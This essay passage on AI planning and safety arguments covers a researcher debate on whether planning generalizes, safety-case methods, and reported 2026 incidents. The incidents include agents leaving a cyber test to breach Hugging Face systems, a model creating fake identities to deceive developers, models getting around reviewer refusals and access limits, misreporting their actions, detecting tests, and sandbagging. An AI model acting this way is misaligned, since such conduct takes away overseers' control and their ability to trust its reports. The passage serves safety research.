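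Claude Opus 4.6 followed such a procedure when it built a code generator after its handwritten Brainfuck program failed. But the underlying model can limit the procedure, as Pang and Wang found when their model dropped a sound method on harder problems. Failing a riddle may therefore be weak evidence about how well a planning procedure works once it starts, but it could still be evidence that the procedure won't always start.

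Gillen's point also means we can't assume the procedure will generalize well. If riddles are a poor test of a reasoning system, we can only find out how it plans by testing the whole system on new obstacles.

MacDermott questioned whether robust planning needs a different kind of algorithm. He compared two chess programs that both search ahead, one using excellent learned judgments of positions and the other a few handwritten rules. The first plays much better, though internally it is no more of a planner. Language models might similarly become competent planners by getting better at what they already do, while keeping some odd gaps. Gillen replied that he would count any algorithm that gets past unforeseen obstacles as consequentialist, however messy its parts. This doesn't resolve their disagreement about how large the gaps would be.

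### The "blah" thought experiment

MacDermott then proposed three thought experiments to show that a good planner could have habits that don't serve its goal. In the first, a developer trains a research agent to write only "blah" whenever the prompt contains that word. MacDermott was more than 80% confident that the agent would usually learn a simple exception that bypasses its planning, instead of planning how to write "blah".

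Gillen replied that one can't infer the mechanism from the behavior alone. The agent might think "blah" was beautiful, or believe it would be punished for writing anything else. The same weights produce every word, which gives some reason to expect the same algorithm in every context. He also offered a counterexample, the string dQw4w9WgXcQ, which language models have seen very often and which almost always ends in Q. If training creates simple exceptions so easily, a model should be unable to write the string with a different last letter, even on request.

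MacDermott answered that a model's usual methods already predict the Q, so training doesn't push the model to bypass them. In his example, the usual methods predict the wrong word every time, so training strongly pushes the model to learn an exception. Gillen accepted this for the single word "blah", but not for longer and more complicated behavior.

MacDermott is probably right about "blah", but that case is very different from the one about computing power. A single word triggers the exception, the answer requires no thought, and the developer deliberately trained the exception in. A research agent would notice that it needed more computing power while it was already planning, and it would have no exception for that situation unless someone had trained one in. The thought experiment therefore makes it plausible that developers can create a boundary, but gives little reason to think that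 one will form on its own. MacDermott suggested testing the idea by training a real network to run a complex algorithm, adding the "blah" task, and then examining whether the network had modified the algorithm or bypassed it.

In the second thought experiment, the developer forbids the letter g in the agent's written reasoning. MacDermott expects the agent to find synonyms but to become less likely to use techniques with names like "graph aggregation". Gillen thinks this is likely for problems with many solutions. If a problem has only one solution, he expects the agent to find it despite the ban, because giving up on such problems during training would have lowered its score.

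An agent that runs short of computing power can usually ask for more or run a smaller experiment, so a mild bias against taking over other machines might be enough to deter it. The bias would be much less reliable once every permitted option had failed.

The third thought experiment rewards an agent for doing research in the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, with GPT-4 as the judge. MacDermott thinks the agent would come to ignore some effective strategies. Gillen replied that over six months the agent might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and try to have more of them. He conceded that factors other than goals influence an agent's behavior and that training can instill them, but he thinks planning will often override them. MacDermott expects them to last.

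### Planning as a bundle of habits

People don't seem to plan equally well in every part of life. A chess player who thinks ten moves ahead may never have planned for retirement. One explanation is that human planning is a set of separate behaviors, learned mostly from other people. On this view, people save for retirement because those around them do, and they have no general procedure for finding the best way to reach distant goals. If AI systems learned to plan in the same way, we would have less reason to expect planning in one domain to spread to all the others.

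This view supports MacDermott's claim that an AI can be a planner in some activities and not in others. But some habits in the bundle are very general, such as asking who might have what you need. An agent with enough general habits would behave much like Gillen's research agent, and Gillen says he too imagines realistic agents as a "hacky mess". A bundle of learned habits can also be enough to do harm, since human fraudsters presumably learn to plan piecemeal like everyone else.

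### Specialized systems

Some researchers have proposed deliberately confining AI systems to limited domains. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of one agent with broad goals. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses specialization as one way to limit what a misaligned system can do.

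*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that most plans capable of achieving something very hard, such as curing cancer, involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people. In the comments, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task but clearly fails for chess, so anyone who uses it has to explain which tasks are hard enough for it to apply.

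One reply to Ngo was that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is difficult but involves little contact with the outside world, while founding a billion-dollar company requires dealing with people and competitors. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world. He argued that evolution pushed humans hard towards pursuing goals in the world, so an AI might surpass us in much intellectual work while being much less of an agent. He also acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system could take over easily even if that was not its greatest strength.

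Commercial AI has not specialized in this way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, describes the model as state of the art in areas including science, office work, programming and cybersecurity. The model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. It was also the first model that OpenAI classified as having Critical cyber capability, the level at which the company requires its strictest precautions. Skill at hacking is far short of the ability to take over the world, but OpenAI's leading model became good at dangerous tasks as well as science.

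Narrow fine-tuning alone also wouldn't firmly limit a system to one domain. MacDermott's research agent begins as a model with broad knowledge, and training it on research wouldn't remove what it knows about networks or people. Designers who wanted a firmer limit would have to leave out the knowledge or tools needed for harmful actions, which would make the system less useful.

### How unfamiliar harmful plans are

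Whether planning generalizes across domains matters less if the harmful plans are in domains that developers already train for. Hacking draws on programming, one of the most heavily trained subjects. OpenAI classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The classification also applies if the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets from only a high-level goal, which is planning in a harmful domain.

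OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra meets this threshold. Recall of published attacks is unlikely to explain all of its skill. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time on a test built from software flaws of the previous three months, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first version of confinement, that the system cannot plan outside its domain, gives no protection here because the model plans well in the dangerous domain.

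Persuasion is a less clear case. Pretraining text contains a lot of argument, advertising and negotiation, but RLVR is difficult to apply to persuasion. Models may still be good enough at deceiving people to use deception as part of a larger plan. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers in simulated tests.

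Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left an assigned cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. This is weak evidence that planning spreads to untrained domains, since the agents' assigned task was already hacking. But it shows that a system can exceed its permissions without leaving a domain it knows.

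Gillen's example has the same feature. Many of the steps for getting computing power are the same whether or not the agent has permission, and asking a colleague for access is a normal part of research. A system confined to trained domains could therefore still make the harmful plan. To avoid it, the system would have to recognize which resources it may use and keep to them even when that stops it from finishing its work.

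### Tests of whether models stay within their task

After the July incident, OpenAI tested what a model does when a task is extremely difficult or impossible. It took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added another target to the surrounding test system. Attacking that target was easier than solving the problem, but it was outside the task. In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

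The table compares this result with three other tests. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| What the model did | Tested by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target outside its hacking task | OpenAI | 48 | 0 |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | OpenAI | 5 | 0 |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64 | 19 |
| Completed an unauthorized attack through other software (simulated) | AISI | 6.3 | 29.2 |

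Astra was better at hacking than Sol, solving 42.4% of the problems in the full benchmark compared with Sol's 30.3%, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why Astra left the additional target alone. The result in the first row is therefore evidence about propensity. The second version of confinement, that a system can make such plans but does not, held in this test.

It is less clear that it held for the reason MacDermott gives. He imagines an agent to which the harmful strategy doesn't occur. OpenAI says its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks, which is closer to Gillen's picture of an agent that has learned a rule. One measurement fits MacDermott's account better. On the same problems, 43% of Sol's sampled attempts included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely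 than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, so their absence from its written reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't have them.

OpenAI says the zero result does not show that Astra will respect every limit. The test involved only two planted services and unusually hard problems, and the model may have recognized that it was being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

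AISI's result points the other way, because Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than Sol. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. In some cases it reasoned that an action was outside its permission but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Here the idea clearly did occur to the model, and its restraint failed. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests, and AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model.

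Some of the difference between the two results may come from what the tests counted. AISI counted completed attacks, so its figure depends on both a<sub>d</sub> and c<sub>d</sub>. Sol might have attempted attacks as often as Astra but failed more of them. Astra's restraint may also have depended on how closely a situation resembled its training. If so, staying within scope is also a skill limited by the training distribution, and unfamiliar situations could make a model less safe as well as less capable.

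Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to act beyond its authorization without checking back. The model also did not always accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards.

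Digital Trends adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described how hard it is to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is close to what we would expect from Gillen's argument, since a developer who rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also teach it to treat a missing permission as one of them. The case doesn't prove that an agent that is better at getting past obstacles will always overstep its permissions, since GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol and more restrained in OpenAI's own tests.

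OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. This makes the second version of confinement harder to check, because a model that detects a test may stay within its task during the test and behave differently in ordinary use.

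## What a present weakness can support in a safety argument

A model that can detect tests may show restraint only while it is being tested. Inability looks more dependable, since a model that really can't make a harmful plan won't carry one out, whether or not it notices a test. But premise 3 is about future systems, which nobody can test yet, so a sceptic needs some reason to think that a gap in ability seen today will still exist later.

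### Why a gap says little about its own future

Suppose the models' weakness on unfamiliar planning tasks is either a lasting limit of systems trained in this way (L) or a temporary one that a few more generations will remove (T). Let G be the observation of a gap today. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a lasting limit after we have seen the gap:

$$P(L \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(G \mid L)\,P(L) + P(G \mid T)\,P(T)}$$

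The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Start with even odds between the two explanations. A lasting limit should nearly always show up in tests, so let the gap have probability 0.95 under L. A passing limit should usually show up too, because it hasn't passed yet, so let the probability under T be 0.80. Then

$$P(L \mid G) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 0.54$$

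Seeing the gap has raised our estimate only from 50% to 54%, because the gap is just 1.19 times as likely under one explanation as under the other. Someone who began at 20% would end at 23%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 83%, so they would disagree about as much as before.

More experiments of the same kind don't help much, because experiments on one generation of models aren't independent. Ten gaps would raise the probability from 50% to 85% if they were independent evidence, but if the weakness is temporary and hasn't passed yet, all ten experiments will probably show it.

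A change over time is more informative. Suppose later models show a smaller gap, which has probability 0.2 under a lasting limit and 0.7 under a passing one. Multiplying these into the calculation gives

$$P(L \mid G, \text{shrinking}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.80 \times 0.7} \approx 0.25$$

In the real results, retention ratios did not rise steadily from one model to the next, even as scores on obfuscated tasks climbed. The gap might also have shrunk because developers trained towards the test, and we would expect that effect under either explanation. Let k be the probability that developers trained towards the test, and suppose such training shrinks the gap 80% of the time whether or not the limit is lasting. The probability of shrinkage is then 0.8k + 0.2(1 − k) under L and 0.8k + 0.7(1 − k) under T.

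| Probability of training towards the test | Probability of a lasting limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 1 | 54% |

In the last row, the shrinkage is not evidence either way, so the estimate returns to 54%. A sceptic who shows that developers trained towards a test therefore removes evidence against a lasting limit but does not add evidence for one. However, if developers are more likely to train towards a test when general methods have failed, the estimate could rise above 54%.

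### The case for a lasting limit

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State work on planning that produced PlanBench, no longer disputes that models have improved. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) credit models that write long chains of reasoning with recent advances in general planning. In the group's earlier designs, a language model proposed plans and a verifier, a program that checks solutions, rejected the bad ones while the system was in use. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the advances to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which moves the checking into training. They describe this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters.

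If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, we should expect models to improve mainly where developers have a verifier, and much less in negotiation or persuasion. They also warn against treating the written steps as evidence of reasoning, because training rewards the final answer and doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct. A sensible-looking derivation would then be weak evidence that a model has a general method.

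The paper's account could be tested in domains unlike any that a verifier covered in training. If a model planned well there, its success would be hard to explain as compiled verification. But compiled verification need not be a shallow skill. The paper itself mentions a saying, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists of moving the testing of ideas into the process that generates them.

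Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, locates the limit in the design of language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that almost no current agent can predict the outcome of its own actions. He thinks planning requires a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state:

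$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with a model that predicts the results of its actions can try out different sequences of actions internally and choose the one that leads to the best result. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's view that language models have no real ability to search for an answer, and that step-by-step reasoning is a very inefficient way of forcing them to approximate that search.

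GPT-6 Astra's behavior in the ARC-AGI-3 games poses a problem for this view, because the programs it wrote to predict what a game would do next amount to a world model in LeCun's sense. He would presumably reply that a grid of colored cells is far simpler than the physical world, where he thinks these systems are helpless. Gamble quotes his criterion for intelligence as solving "new problems you've not been trained to solve". A language model that did this reliably would count against his view and might change his mind, but the criterion is hard to apply to a model whose training data are secret.

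In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. He saw the Apple team's puzzle results as further confirmation. His argument is somewhat persuasive because the same kind of failure has recurred in networks of very different size and design. In the Bayesian example, that history would be a reason to choose a prior above 50%.

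In December 2024, Marcus also made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that success on eight of them by that date would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. The systems may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten separate systems would not count. The task closest to premise 3 is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.

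The bet is a better test of general intelligence than of safety. Three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI can miss only two tasks under the bet's terms, so it would have to manage at least one of these three. But a system could fail all three and still plan a serious cyberattack.

None of these sceptics treats the limit as a source of safety. LeCun told his audience at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. Marcus worries about rapid progress in AI without matching progress on aligning it with human values.

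### Successors built to lack the limit

Even a proven limit of language models would not be evidence about a successor designed to lack it. LeCun is trying to build such a successor at his company, AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. In a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he describes systems that learn world models from sensory input, keep a consistent memory and plan their actions, possibly at several levels of detail. If he is right about language models and succeeds with their replacement, premise 3 fails because the weakness that seemed to support it prompted him to build systems without it. He also wants the new systems to be safe by design, so their safety would depend on that design and not on any inability to plan.

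A design change much smaller than a new paradigm can remove a weakness. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) trained transformers on sequences of up to 50 actions from planning problems and tested them on sequences of 200. The baseline networks did poorly on the longer sequences, but a variant called the SB Transformer, also trained to predict the next item, was nearly perfect. Someone who had tested only the baselines might have concluded that next-token prediction can't handle long sequences of actions. The experiment used artificial planning domains, so it doesn't show that a similar change would help a large language model.

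Tools outside the network may also supply what the model lacks. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, suggest that progress may require mechanisms for explicitly tracking the current state and for structured search. An agent that can store notes and run a search program has a version of both.

### The case for a passing limit

Corrêa and colleagues use models' scores to argue that the old consensus about planning is out of date. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead looks inside the models for signs that they have settled on later words before writing earlier ones. To write "an" correctly, for example, a model has to anticipate that the next word begins with a vowel sound. In the one model family studied, larger models planned more.

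This supports the view that scale helps, but the paper found no single planning mechanism. A model might plan for the choice between "a" and "an" but not for the rhyme in a couplet, because the first matters more for predicting text and a small model can't learn both. The paper concludes that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks. Planning a few words ahead is very different from planning a research project, but if the pattern holds there too, the choice between L and T is too simple. The limit could disappear in one domain after another while the model remained weak in domains where planning was rare in its training.

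Other critics object to inferring a permanent limit from a failed test, but don't claim to know what comes next. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, written days after the Apple paper appeared, argues that the Apple results do not establish the "fundamental limitations" that paper's authors inferred. This argument only requires that the limit could be temporary, which is easier to defend than a prediction that it will be.

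### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on specific tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasting contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the actual score fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most and did so again in the second year, although machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by then.

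Experts have underestimated progress more recently too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks.

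A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. By that count, models as a group went from three problems to five. The experts were still wrong about the number they were asked to predict, but their error is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it first appears.

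The closest thing to a forecast of brittleness comes from Jessica Taylor. In 2023, language models failed a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. Taylor wouldn't have been surprised if models learned to solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but she expected them to still fail a similar one that people find easy. In her later review, *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

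The same review also shows that sceptics are sometimes right. Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected had overestimated AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that it would probably be smarter than any single human. She notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2025, and she judged him correct.

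Benchmark forecasts for 2025 also did not show a general tendency to underestimate progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in one survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. One participant, who reviewed their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores.

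This record shows that informed people's forecasts about particular tests have been off by years, and that some were proved wrong within weeks. A safety argument that depends on a weakness lasting should allow for errors of that size. The record doesn't justify assuming that every weakness will soon disappear. It is also weaker evidence about planning in domains without any test, because it concerns tests that developers could see and train for.

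### What an inability argument has to show

Safety cases can already use evidence that a system can't do something, and *Safety Cases* sets out the usual steps. A red team, people who take the attacker's side, lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and easier than the listed strategies, so that a system unable to do the tasks should also be unable to carry out the strategies. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks, that the failure isn't due to weak elicitation, that it will last for the whole deployment, and that the red team hasn't missed much.

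For elicitation, the guide recommends fine-tuning the system on demonstrations by people who can do the task. This can still miss an ability if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the system can succeed only by a method they don't show. For example, Opus 4.6 wrote Brainfuck by building a generator in Python, and a tester who had trained it on handwritten Brainfuck could have overlooked that method.

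In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyberattacks. They want testers to match a sophisticated attacker by giving the model tools such as a web browser, building software around it, fine-tuning it, and revising their approach until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little gain. Testers also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this.

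How far a system falls short of a dangerous task matters because elicitation is never complete. *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of each dangerous task. If a system fails even a much easier version, a better prompt or tool probably won't enable it to do the dangerous one. If it fails the dangerous task but passes a slightly easier version, a small improvement might be enough for it to succeed.

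Coverage is the hardest condition to meet, and the one to which brittleness is relevant. The guide acknowledges that an AI might devise a harmful strategy the red team never considered, and says developers could argue against this by testing the system's planning. A finding that the system plans badly outside familiar domains would seem to give them the evidence they need.

Brittleness makes proxy tasks less trustworthy. When a system fails a proxy, an evaluator who concludes that it would also fail the real task is assuming that skill carries over between the two. If renaming the blocks in a puzzle can make performance collapse, a system might fail an oddly worded proxy and still succeed at the real task. The more a system's competence depends on its training distribution, the more closely each proxy must resemble the dangerous task it represents, and the more proxies a developer needs.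 A low score on unfamiliar puzzles is not a substitute for testing other domains.

Goemans and colleagues propose testing for conventional attacks. For novel attacks, they propose monitoring after release rather than relying on the system's inability, with procedures for revising the safety case and taking the system offline. They also note that developers have a commercial incentive to choose proxy tasks on which their system does badly. Benchmark designers have other reasons for choosing tasks that models fail, but a safety case that used those tasks would have the same bias.

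Some doubt will remain after all this work, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies a method for estimating confidence to the same cyber template, treats such doubt as a normal part of a safety case. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the harm. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that planning will stay within trained domains in future systems and offers no other protection. For the overall risk to stay below 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe if the sceptic is wrong has to be under 2%. With the 54% from the first calculation, that chance has to be under about 0.2%, so almost all of the reassurance would have to come from something other than the limit on planning.

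### When the argument expires

An inability argument covers a stated period of deployment, and a developer who wants to extend that period has to assess the system again. *Safety Cases* rates such arguments as potentially strong but only weakly applicable to very powerful AI. It argues that a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need other arguments, when the stakes will be higher.

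OpenAI can no longer base a safety argument for GPT-6 Astra on weak hacking ability, because it classified the model as having Critical cyber capability in September 2026. Forecasters expect other abilities to keep improving too. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for developers to keep reviewing a system's capabilities throughout its life, which is standard practice in other safety-critical industries.

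New tools, like new training, can invalidate a safety argument based on a model's present weakness. For example, a safety case based on GPT-5.4's first results in obscure programming languages would no longer have held once researchers gave the same model a workspace.

A present weakness can support only a claim about one system. A developer can say that a model can't carry out certain harmful plans because, after serious elicitation and with the tools it will actually have, it failed by a wide margin on tasks that represent those plans. The claim holds until someone changes the model's training or gives it better tools. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure in Brainfuck, despite all the help it had, is close to the kind of evidence required, but nobody fine-tuned the model on the task.

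Such a claim can support a decision to release a particular system, but it doesn't support premise 3, because the next model will need its own tests. The claim is also harder to make for a model whose weights anyone can download, because other people can retrain that model or build new tools for it, and the developer can't withdraw the copies once the argument no longer holds.
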